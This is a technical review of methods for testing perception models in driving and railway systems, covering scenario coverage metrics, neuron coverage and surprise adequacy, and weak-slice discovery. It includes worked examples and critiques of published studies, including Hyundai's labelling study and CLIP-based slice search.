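The demonstration used six conditions for a detector of cars ahead: weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there was a car ahead, and whether there was an oncoming car. Five existing images, apparently all taken in rain, and six generated ones covered every possible pair of values from different conditions. By my count of the categories, there are 69 such pairs and 72 full combinations of all six conditions, so the 11 images covered at most 15% of the full combinations.

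The difficulty of calculating coverage depends mainly on the constraints. Without constraints, a computer can calculate k-projection coverage quickly for any fixed k. With constraints, it must also check whether each combination is possible, which means solving a small satisfiability problem for each one. These problems can take very long to solve in the worst case, but their number stays manageable. Coverage of full combinations is harder still to calculate, because the computer would have to count every solution to the whole set of constraints.

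When only single values matter, a simple procedure finds the smallest set of new images that fills all the gaps. For triples of values, even deciding whether one new image could raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Adding the image that raises coverage most at each step is a sensible compromise, though the final set may be larger than necessary.

### Comparing test data with training data

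Coverage of the ODD takes no account of what the model learned from. Set difference coverage compares two datasets directly:

SDCC(A, B) = number of combinations in A but not in B / number of combinations in A

If 300 of the 1,500 pairs in a test set never occur in the training data, the share of unseen pairs is 20%. Engineers would like this share to predict errors, since models tend to do worse on unfamiliar data.

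Cody and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They formed the combinations from four properties of each image: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network, an autoencoder, compresses it to a few numbers.

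| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated images' pairs absent from training | Accuracy if all pairs are familiar | Accuracy if any pair is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Accuracy falls as the share in the third column rises, and Cody and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage correlates with error. But that column measures what the test images lack. The fourth column, the share of test pairs that are new to the model, is a more natural warning sign, and it shows no clear trend. The correlation also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder's regions, which no one would list as conditions in an ODD.

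The last two columns are more encouraging because, at every angle, the network did worse on images with at least one unfamiliar pair. Set difference coverage may therefore be better at picking out difficult images than at scoring whole datasets. However, fine-tuning the network only on the images with unfamiliar pairs did not improve its average accuracy.

In another experiment, Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits rotated by 15° and a second on digits rotated by 0°, 15° and 30°, then tested both at 30°, 45° and 60°. Of the 30,000 test images, 232 had a pair missing from the second network's training set, compared with 1,337 for the first. The second network was also more accurate overall, at about 85% versus 73%. This is weak evidence for coverage, because the second network had 12,000 training images instead of 9,000 and had trained on one of the test angles, 30°.

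Cody and Freeman looked for the same link in six tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They compared the training data with the test cases that a model classified correctly, and separately with those it got wrong. The difference between the two results varied considerably across datasets. When they transformed the features beforehand to push the classes further apart, the difference grew in 10 of 18 comparisons, stayed about the same in five and shrank in three.

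I would not put much weight on these results. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from each group, and a small group will lack more of them than a large one even if its members are ordinary. An accurate model makes few errors, so its group of errors is small, which would explain why they found larger differences for more accurate models. They also learned the transformations from all the data, including the test cases and their correct classes.

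Neither study used images of roads or railways, so whether set difference coverage predicts a perception model's errors there remains an open question.

### Coverage of recorded drives

Teams that test whole driving systems often keep databases of recorded events, such as another car cutting in. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes between whether the scenarios in such a database cover the ODD and whether they cover everything in the recordings.

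For the first, they combine types of scenario with tags taken from the ODD:

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of scenario types)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios of type C with tag L, and n is the minimum number that the team requires. De Gelder and colleagues applied this measure to HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, using ten scenario types and 18 tags for the kind, position and movement of nearby vehicles. Coverage was 100% at n = 10. At n = 100, nine of the 180 combinations of type and tag fall short, and coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%. The counts overstate the variety of the data because the researchers treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the one under test, so a single manoeuvre can appear several times from different viewpoints.

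This formula resembles pair coverage, but it doesn't combine tags with each other. If "fog" and "night" were tags, one cut-in in fog and another at night would satisfy it, even if the database contained no foggy nights.

For the second question, de Gelder and colleagues measured how much of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario, and found that about 75% did. In the rest, no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding a type for "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100%, but they point out that a type as vague as "driving on a motorway" could do the same without adding useful information.

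*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges features in a tree, with rules for which can occur together. A logical formula determines whether each feature is present. For example, a vehicle is "in a junction" if it spends at least 80% of a recorded segment on a road that is part of one. Each permitted set of features is a scenario class, and coverage is the share of these classes that occur in the recordings.

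They tested the method on 100 simulated drives of five minutes each, which they cut into 113,767 segments, again by following every vehicle separately. The result depended heavily on how much of the tree they used:

| Features included | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Layout, signs and other road users | 48% |
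| Whole tree | 26% |

The same recordings therefore yield either complete coverage or 26%, and neither figure means much without the list of features. The whole tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many to study, so Schallau and colleagues looked instead for pairs of features that never occurred together, which were much more informative. One pair was overtaking at a red light, which a team might rule out, and another was a stop sign in heavy traffic, which it should probably test.

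For a perception model, the main difference between these methods is what the team counts:

| Method | What the team counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| k-projection or t-way coverage | Combinations of k conditions in the images | All possible combinations of k conditions |
| Set difference coverage | Combinations in one dataset that another lacks | All combinations in the first dataset |
| Tag coverage | Scenarios of each type with each tag, up to a minimum | The minimum for every type and tag |
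| Time coverage | Recorded moments that belong to a scenario | All recorded moments |
| Scenario class coverage | Permitted sets of features that occur | All permitted sets of features |

Only the first method directly measures which combinations of conditions a set of single images contains. The methods for recorded drives account for manoeuvres and timing, which single images cannot show, but a database can contain every manoeuvre and still have no images taken in fog.

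### How a high figure can mislead

One railway test set reached 99.71% pair coverage although it contained no fog. With 20 conditions of three values each, for example, fog belongs to only 57 of the 1,710 pairs, so a test set with no foggy images could still score 96.7%. If nobody had listed fog as a value, the same test set could score 100%. The calculation cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the list, such as a dirty lens or smoke from a fire beside the track.

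A test set can also reach complete coverage with very few images. In the same case, a random image contains any given pair with a probability of one in nine, so some image always covers at least a ninth of the pairs still uncovered. After 64 images chosen this way, at most 1,710 × (8/9)⁶⁴ pairs remain, which is less than one, so every pair is covered. A similar calculation gives 274 images for every triple. Few engineers would trust a model tested on only 64 images, even if it passed on all of them.

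Interactions among more than k conditions can escape entirely. Consider four images:

- fog, night, nobody on the track
- fog, day, a person on the track
- clear, night, a person on the track
- clear, day, nobody on the track.

The test set covers every pair of attributes, including fog at night, a person in fog and a person at night. But no image shows a person in fog at night, which is probably the hardest case for the model and the one most likely to kill someone.

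Even when a test set includes a combination of conditions, it may not include the right examples of it. For instance, a person 5 metres from the camera and a person 200 metres away both count as "person in fog" unless distance is one of the conditions.

### Weights, minimum counts and reviews

The usual remedy for too few images is to require more. The weights are multiplied, so if fog and night each have a weight of 10, the team needs 100 images of fog at night. If a model fails on 40% of images in some combination of conditions, a single image has a 60% chance of missing the weakness, while ten independent images have only a 0.6% chance. But successive images from one fog bank are not independent, so counting separate journeys would be better.

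The weights also need to be justified. Because they are multiplied together, small changes to several of them can greatly change the amount of data required. De Gelder and colleagues use the same minimum for every cell, which is easier to defend but treats harmless and deadly combinations alike. They leave the question of how much coverage is enough to future research.

The team can raise k for the conditions whose interactions matter most, provided it identifies them correctly. Covering all triples of 20 conditions with three values each means checking 30,780 combinations, but five such conditions have only 243 full combinations. A railway team could require all 243 for weather, light, distance, and a person's clothing and position, and require only pairs elsewhere.

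Weights and minimums cannot apply to a condition that is not on the list, so omissions need a different remedy. Reviewers can compare the ODD with standard taxonomies, accident reports and recordings from service. The US regulator's questions to Tesla about fog, glare and airborne dust, for example, came from crashes and not from the developer's own categories. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions that a vehicle actually meets. They do not offer a way to measure how much of the target operational domain the ODD includes, so for now that judgment depends on the reviewers' knowledge of the route.

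## Measures taken from inside the neural network

To take measures from inside the network, engineers run the model on an image, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and compare them with the numbers for other images. Unusual numbers may reveal an operating condition that nobody listed or labelled, such as smoke beside the track. Most of these measures don't need ground truth either, so a team can apply them to months of unlabelled recordings.

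A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on one number, its activation. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so a neuron is either off (zero) or on (positive).

### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that exceed a chosen threshold t on at least one test image:

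coverage = number of neurons above t for at least one image / number of neurons

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network because processing almost any image executes all the code.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, a team tests three images, and every neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1 in training:

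| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

At t = 0, three of the four neurons are on for at least one image, so coverage is 75%. At t = 0.5, it falls to 50% because neuron 2 never gets above 0.4. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes several finer variants. Cheng and colleagues add one that treats each neuron as a yes-or-no condition and applies k-projection coverage to the layer.

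| Measure | What the images have to cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Each quarter of each neuron's training range | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Boundary coverage | Values below and above each neuron's training range | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Each neuron, as the most active in the layer | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Neuron k-activation, k = 2 | Each on-off combination of each pair of neurons | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
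| Full activation patterns | Each on-off combination of all four neurons | 3 of 16 (18.8%) |

Full on-off patterns are impractical for larger layers because there are too many of them. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns (about 10⁷⁷), but only 130,560 on-off combinations of neuron pairs.

All nine missing pair combinations in the example have either neuron 4 on or two of the other neurons off. This is much less helpful than learning that "fog at night" is missing, because a camera crew doesn't know what to photograph to turn neuron 4 on. Teams therefore tend to generate images that fill such gaps, as Sahu and Carlan did for stop signs.

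Cheng and colleagues also propose a check on images that share a scenario. They group the images by how many neurons are on and report the share that fall outside the largest group and its immediate neighbours. Suppose 200 images are labelled "fog". If most of them turn on 40 to 60% of the layer's neurons but six turn on over 80%, those six are worth checking, because the label may be wrong or "fog" may cover very different levels of visibility.

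### Surprise and uncertainty

Neuron coverage describes a whole test set, while surprise adequacy scores each image by how far its activations lie from those recorded in training. An image's activations are together called its activation trace, which engineers usually take from one or a few late layers.

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The distance-based version finds the nearest training trace of the same class. It divides the distance from the new trace to that trace by the distance from that trace to the nearest one of any other class, so a high score suggests that the image lies near a boundary between classes.

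A faster version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

surprise = √((a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the new trace, and μ and S are the mean and covariance matrix of the training traces. The formula measures the new trace's deviation from the mean relative to how much the training traces vary in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 in training. An image that raises only the first neuron 0.3 above its mean has a surprise of 3, while one that raises only the second by the same amount has a surprise of 1.

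Uncertainty-based ranking uses only the network's output, not its inner layers. A classifier normally gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The simplest measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the highest score. Another measure, DeepGini, is 1 minus the sum of the squared scores. For a pixel with scores of 0.5 for track, 0.3 for road and 0.2 for vegetation, these measures give 0.5 and 0.62. For a pixel with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, they give 0.1 and 0.18.

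*TopoMap* (2025) notes that measures of this kind work only for classification. Monte Carlo dropout also works for models that predict a quantity, such as a distance. It runs the model on the same image several times, with random neurons switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs differ.

For segmentation, a team can calculate uncertainty for each pixel, but it must decide how to combine many thousands of values into one. Detection is more awkward because a detector that misses a pedestrian draws no box, so there may be no score to rank unless engineers also examine the candidates it rejected.

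### Surprise adequacy at Hyundai

*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for these measures in driving. It studies a segmentation model that Hyundai had trained on 16,549 images from fisheye cameras, with a test set of 2,186 images. Labelling such images is expensive because people have to colour in every region. The paper estimates that labelling one second of video would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars, based on Google's public prices and three workers per region.

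Their method works on pixels rather than whole images:

1. Sample pixels of each class from 10,000 training images, and record the activations behind each pixel.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of 10,000 of these traces for each class.
3. For a new image, sample 1,000 pixels from each class that the model predicts, and average their surprise.

They then compared surprise with IoU using Spearman's rank correlation, which would be −1 if IoU always fell as surprise rose and about 0 if the two were unrelated.

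| Class | Likelihood-based surprise | Mahalanobis surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Road | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Vehicles | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Road markings | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Lanes | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| Area outside the road | −0.21 | −0.22 |

The result in the last row is weak, probably because the labellers put everything outside the road into one class. The Mahalanobis version performed about as well as the likelihood-based one and was about 220 times as fast.

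The images with the highest surprise mostly showed complicated shadows, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night, while those with the lowest showed mostly empty road. A team that had not listed headlights as a condition could add them to its ODD description after seeing these images.

To estimate the saving in labelling, Kim and colleagues left out the images with the lowest surprise and treated the model's output on them as correct. When they skipped 40% of the images, the true IoU for vehicles in those images averaged about 0.9. When they skipped up to 50%, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. They conclude that the method can save up to half the labelling cost with negligible inaccuracy.

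Whether the inaccuracy is negligible depends on the purpose. Counting 40% of the images as perfect when their IoU is 0.9 raises the overall average by about 4 percentage points. Vehicles appear in 972 of the test images, so skipping half of those could leave unchecked up to about 24 images on which the model segmented the vehicles badly.

The labelling results also lack a comparison with random selection. If a team only wants the average IoU, it can label a random half of the test set and get an unbiased estimate without calculating surprise. Surprise is worth calculating only if selecting images by it reveals more failures per labelled image, which the correlations suggest it would.

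Kim and colleagues did include random choice in their retraining experiment. They started with 16,750 images from a second batch, which gave an IoU of 38.31% for vehicle bodies, and added images with high surprise, low surprise or no selection:

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 43.29% | 43.05% | 42.46% |
| 3,375 | 42.53% | 43.97% | 42.69% |
| 5,025 | 43.92% | 43.59% | 44.17% |

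They cautiously suggest that high surprise helps when a team can add only a few images. I doubt the table shows even this. In the first row, high surprise beats random choice by 0.83 points, but they trained one model per cell, and doubling the number of high-surprise images lowered the IoU by about as much (0.76 points), which is probably chance.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They altered sets of 100 images with two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to mislead a model. They added a term that pushed the activations to be more even, which raised coverage, and varied its strength to produce 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Two of these networks predict steering angles from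 road images.

In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, neuron coverage was a poor guide to which image sets would mislead the networks. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and how often the networks were misled, and 33 were negative. Only 1 of 64 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and how natural the images looked, and 44 were negative. For one steering network, the correlation between coverage and a standard measure of unnaturalness reached 0.97. Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, two earlier generators that use neuron coverage, and found that many road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

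This is strong evidence against generating images to maximise coverage, but weaker evidence against using coverage to choose among real photographs. The added term interfered with the attack, lowering the average success rate from 65% to 35% as its weight rose from 0 to 100,000, so some of the negative correlations may come from the generator rather than from coverage. In *NPC* (2022), neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage both increased with the number of natural errors in a test set, though not always with the number of adversarial ones.

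Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, offer an explanation for the earlier, more favourable results. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space of activations, while natural images were very sparse in it. A search for adversarial examples therefore finds faults throughout that space and raises coverage incidentally. They argue that the faults were probably found because of the search rather than the coverage.

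*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated an earlier experiment and confirmed that coverage-driven generation uncovers fewer defects than methods that follow the model's gradients, which indicate the small changes to an image that most affect the output. However, retraining with gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had found, so the two methods may expose different weaknesses.

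Weiss and Tonella provide the largest comparison of measures for ranking existing images, with 32,200 trained models in four case studies. DeepGini was faster and performed better than the various forms of neuron coverage and surprise coverage (which divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and counts how many contain an image). But ranking by the model's highest class score worked as well as DeepGini. A team should therefore try this first, since it takes almost no computation, and adopt surprise adequacy only if it finds more errors on its own data. The case studies tested classifiers, so the result may not hold for segmentation, where Kim and colleagues did not compare surprise with uncertainty.

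### Criticism and new methods since 2025

Neural Coverage, a criterion proposed in 2023, measures how widely a layer's activations vary and was meant to be less crude than thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score can fall when a team adds tests. If two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding images with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the first two images.

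The criterion's inventors proposed updating the score only when it rises. Under this rule, the score depends on the order of the images. For the same four images, it is 100 when starting with ±10 but 62.5 when starting with ±5. In the researchers' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

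Other recent papers treat structural coverage mainly as something to improve on. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which tests the safety of models that control nerve stimulation, warns that neuron activations often do not correlate with meaningful conclusions about a model's outputs, and adds measures based on inputs and outputs. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares its own ranking method with 23 others and describes structural coverage as less effective. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) lists newer families of ranking methods, including some that perturb the model and some that learn the ranking from data. Nobody seems to have repeated the Hyundai experiment on another segmentation model or on a detector. Doing so would be more informative for perception than another comparison on classifiers.

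### From a new pattern to a useful test

The argument that an image with unusual activations makes a useful test has four steps, and each can fail.

1. **Unusual activations reflect a meaningful difference in the scene.** They may instead reflect noise. Two images can look the same to a person and produce very different activations, as adversarial examples show.
2. **The model is more likely to be wrong on such an image.** The Hyundai correlations support this for surprise, on average. But the method can overlook small objects. Suppose the model labels 60,000 pixels as road and 40 of them are really a child. A random sample of 1,000 of these pixels has about a 51% chance of including none of the child, and one or two pixels would hardly change the average anyway. Fog can also hide a person so completely that the activations resemble those of an empty background, which are familiar from training.
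3. **The image could occur in operation.** Recorded images meet this condition, whereas a road scene that has turned white does not.
4. **The error would matter.** Activations contain no information about braking distance or whether a fence separates the pedestrian from the road. Weiss and Tonella also point out that the rest of a system can sometimes compensate for a model's error.

A team choosing images to label only needs these steps to hold more often than they would for random images. Suppose the team has 100,000 unlabelled frames, the model fails badly on 2% of them, and the budget covers 1,000 labels. A random sample of 1,000 frames would contain about 20 failures. If 10% of the 1,000 highest-ranked frames are failures, the team would find 100 by labelling those instead, and the other 900 labels would cost money but do no harm.

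The team should limit how many frames it takes from each journey, because at 24 frames per second the 1,000 highest-ranked frames could all come from 42 seconds of one drive. It should also label a separate random sample, because the 10% failure rate among the chosen frames is not the model's failure rate in service, and the random sample may reveal failures that the ranking missed.

Proving that testing is adequate requires a much stronger claim, that few serious failures remain once the test set has covered the activation patterns. The small example shows why coverage does not guarantee this. Suppose the next layer reports a person whenever neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2. It reports a person in image 1, where the activations are 0.9 and 0.3. Another image with activations of 0.3 and 0.9 has the same on-off pattern, but the model would report nobody, so a correct result on image 1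 is no evidence that the model is right about the other image.

High coverage can also be very easy to reach. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' study, test sets of only 100 original images covered 95% of one image classifier's neurons at a threshold of 0, but only 1.3% at a threshold of 0.75. No safety goal determines which threshold is right, so an assessor can learn very little from a report of "95% neuron coverage".

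After retraining, a neuron may respond to something different, so the team has to calculate neuron coverage again, even though the test set's ODD coverage stays the same. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) notes that this can be costly because teams retrain so often. It recommends combining such measures with others that do not depend on the network's structure.

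## Finding the conditions in which a model fails most often

Measures taken from inside the network can pick out images on which the model will probably fail, but they do not show what those images have in common. A team needs a description, such as "pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars at night", before it can collect more similar images or lower a train's speed in those conditions. Engineers call the search for such descriptions slice discovery. They look for weak slices, which are subsets of the data on which the model errs clearly more often than on the data as a whole.

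A useful slice, such as "pedestrians in the dark", must be defined by a rule that a person can apply without seeing the model's output. In the earlier example, the model missed 60 of 2,000 pedestrians. A group of exactly those 60 has a miss rate of 100%, but it is useless because nobody can tell whether the next pedestrian belongs to it until the model has missed them.

### Clusters and named attributes

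Some methods group images without predefined categories. A neural network can turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods that look for clusters of errors among embeddings. Spotlight uses embeddings from the last layers of the model under test. Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and generates a description of each cluster.

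Clustering can reveal a condition that nobody had thought of, but someone still has to work out what the cluster means. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried two clustering methods, Domino and Spotlight, on an image classifier that failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Domino's first cluster contained 11,726 photographs, with an error rate of 62%, and its generated descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person". The cluster held 64% of all the failures, so it was close to the trivial result of grouping all the failures together. Spotlight's first cluster had an error rate of 92% and no description.

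People had already labelled these photographs with 40 attributes, so the researchers could look up the true weak slices. Nearly all of the worst slices involved hats, probably because the classifier took the hat for the main object. A third clustering method, SVM FD, produced the description "a photo of a person wearing a hat" but missed the combinations on which the classifier did even worse, such as a woman wearing a hat.

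The alternative is to start from named attributes. If every image has labels for attributes such as weather, light and clothing, a program can calculate the error rate for each value and each combination of values. Every slice therefore has a description from the start. This search has the same limitation as k-projection coverage, in that it cannot find a weakness that depends on an attribute nobody listed.

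### Trading error against size

A search over combinations will always turn up tiny slices with very high error rates, so it needs a way to weigh error against size. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, use this score:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset, and α sets how much the error rate counts. The whole dataset scores zero, and a slice must score above zero to be reported. Suppose a model misses 5% of 10,000 pedestrians and α is 0.95, the value that Gannamaneni and colleagues use:

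| Slice | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2,000 | 15% | 1.90 − 0.20 = 1.70 |
| Night, rain | 200 | 30% | 4.75 − 2.45 = 2.30 |
| Night, rain, dark clothing | 100 | 40% | 6.65 − 4.95 = 1.70 |
| Night, fog | 20 | 100% | 18.05 − 24.95 = −6.90 |

A safety engineer would most want to see the slice in the last row, but the search would never report it. At α = 0.95, a slice has to contain more than about 5% of all the model's errors to score above zero, however high its error rate. By default, SliceLine also ignores slices with fewer than 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is higher. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe α = 0.5 as balancing the two parts of the score, but at that setting no slice can score above zero, because a slice would need more errors than the whole dataset contains. The score is useful for finding common weaknesses, but a team has to check rare,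 dangerous combinations separately.

SliceLine finds the exact set of highest-scoring slices without evaluating every combination of conditions. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove examples and errors from it, so the program can calculate an upper limit on the scores of all narrower slices and skip those that cannot reach the top of the list.

An earlier tool, Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), uses hypothesis tests to find slices whose average loss is significantly higher than that of the remaining data. It also requires a minimum effect size, which is the difference between the two averages measured in standard deviations. If a broad slice qualifies, the tool leaves out the narrower ones inside it. Using misses as the loss, "night" in the table has an effect size of 0.45 and "night, rain" has one of 0.72.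 With a minimum of 0.4, Slice Finder would report "night" and leave out "night, rain", which has twice the miss rate. Sagadeeva and Boehm object to leaving out narrower slices for this reason, although doing so keeps the list short and easy to read.

### Labelling pedestrians with CLIP

Image datasets rarely have the labels that such a search needs. Gannamaneni and colleagues generate them automatically, using attributes that safety experts might put in an ODD description:

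1. Cut each pedestrian out of the images and discard the smallest ones.
2. Have CLIP choose between the values of each attribute, such as "young" or "adult" for age.
3. Record whether the model under test failed on that pedestrian.
4. Check 60 cut-outs for each value by hand, to estimate how many of CLIP's labels are right.
5. Run SliceLine on all single values and pairs of values.

Wrong labels make a weak slice look better than it is, because they mix in pedestrians on whom the model does well. Suppose the model fails on 25% of the pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" and 10% of the others, and that 70% of the "dark clothing" labels and 95% of the other labels are correct. If s is the true error rate for dark clothing and r the true rate for everyone else, then

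0.25 = 0.70 s + 0.30 r
0.10 = 0.05 s + 0.95 r

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (e₁ × q − e₂ × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

where e₁ and e₂ are the observed error rates inside and outside the label, and p and q are the shares of those labels that are correct. In the example, s = (0.2375 − 0.03) / 0.65, or about 32%, and r is about 9%. The true gap is therefore 23 percentage points, while the observed gap was only 15.

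This assumes that the model's errors are independent of CLIP's, meaning that among people who really are wearing dark clothing, the model fails equally often whether or not CLIP labelled them correctly. That may well be false, since a person in deep shadow is hard for both. Suppose CLIP labelled 1,000 people as wearing dark clothing and 4,000 as not, but 200 of the 4,000 were in fact wearing it. If the model fails on 60% of those 200, the true error rate for dark clothing is about 39%, and the corrected figure of 32% is too low. The full formula has extra terms for this dependence, but Gannamaneni and colleagues leave them out because estimating them would take too much work by hand.

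The correction also multiplies the observed gap by 1 / (p + q − 1). This factor is only about 1.5 in the example, but it grows without limit as p + q approaches 1, where the labels contain no information. The algorithm discards slices where p + q − 1 is close to zero.

The face photographs allow a check, because their true attributes are known:

| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
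|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

Among the seven slices that the algorithm ranked highest, the observed error was always too low, and the corrected error was too high in six. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when a team is deciding where to look, but overestimating would be a poor way to estimate a failure rate. The ranking was more accurate than the individual error estimates, since the seven slices included the six that were truly worst.

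They also tested the method on artificial data with nine yes-or-no attributes and about 30 weak slices. When the labels were accurate, the search found almost the same slices with or without the correction. When most labels for an attribute were wrong, the uncorrected search found only the few most obvious slices. Merging its results with those of the corrected search recovered most of the weak slices but also produced some false alarms.

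### Results on road and rail images

Gannamaneni and colleagues then searched for weak slices in three models. BDD100k and Cityscapes are collections of street scenes, and the railway model came from an industrial partner.

| Task and dataset | Overall error | Worst slice reported | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detection, BDD100k | 5.7% | Partly hidden, not blurry (319 people) | 22.1% |
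| Street segmentation, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin (690 people) | 10.5% |
| Railway segmentation, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin (173 people) | 100% |

The finding about partly hidden pedestrians is credible, since the dataset supplies the occlusion labels and hidden people are harder to detect. But all five of the worst BDD100k slices include "not blurry", which is odd because sharp images should be easier. Only 48% of CLIP's "not blurry" labels and 71% of its "blurry" labels were correct, so the correction multiplied the observed gap by 1/0.19, or more than five. Working back from the published figures, the observed gap was only about two percentage points. Each label was checked 60 times, which leaves both percentages uncertain by about six points, so the right multiplier could easily be 4 or 10. The apparent weakness on sharp images may be mostly due to bad labels.

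The 100% in the railway row is suspicious too. The paper lists this slice as 46 points worse than the average, which would make its error rate about 110%. The formula apparently produced a value above 100%, which was then capped. Only 42% of the people CLIP labelled "young" in RailSem19 were young, and only 56% of its "dark skin" labels were right. With labels this inaccurate, dependence between CLIP's errors and the model's, or a poor estimate from 60 samples, could easily push the result past 100%.

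The researchers removed small pedestrians, partly because CLIP cannot label them well and partly because distant people are less urgent for a car. But distant people matter most for a train that needs hundreds of metres to stop. The Cityscapes and RailSem19 tests also included images from the models' own training data, so the error rates on new images are probably higher and the weak slices may be different. A team could use these results as a list of possible weaknesses to check, but it should not quote the percentages.

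### Hypotheses written by a language model

Lists of attributes are a clumsy way to describe relations between objects. The labels "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not distinguish a bicycle hidden by its rider from one behind a parked car. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe a method developed at Apple that writes each possible weakness as a phrase and then tests it:

1. **Write hypotheses.** A language model receives a description of the task and lists situations in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes parts of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features of those descriptions into more hypotheses.
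2. **Match them to objects.** The vision-language model receives a hypothesis and the position of one object, and answers yes or no. The match score is eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ), where y and n are the values it calculates for "yes" and "no" before answering. For y = 2 and n = 0.5, the score is 0.82.
3. **Test whether errors rise with the score.** The program takes the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and slides a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means that the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 of score.

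Matching single objects avoids a common problem with matching whole images, where correctly detected objects obscure the condition linked to a failure. If a detector finds twenty faces in a crowd and misses one behind a scarf, labelling the whole image as a failure does little to link the miss to the scarf. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were right when the method worked on single objects, compared with six when it worked on whole images.

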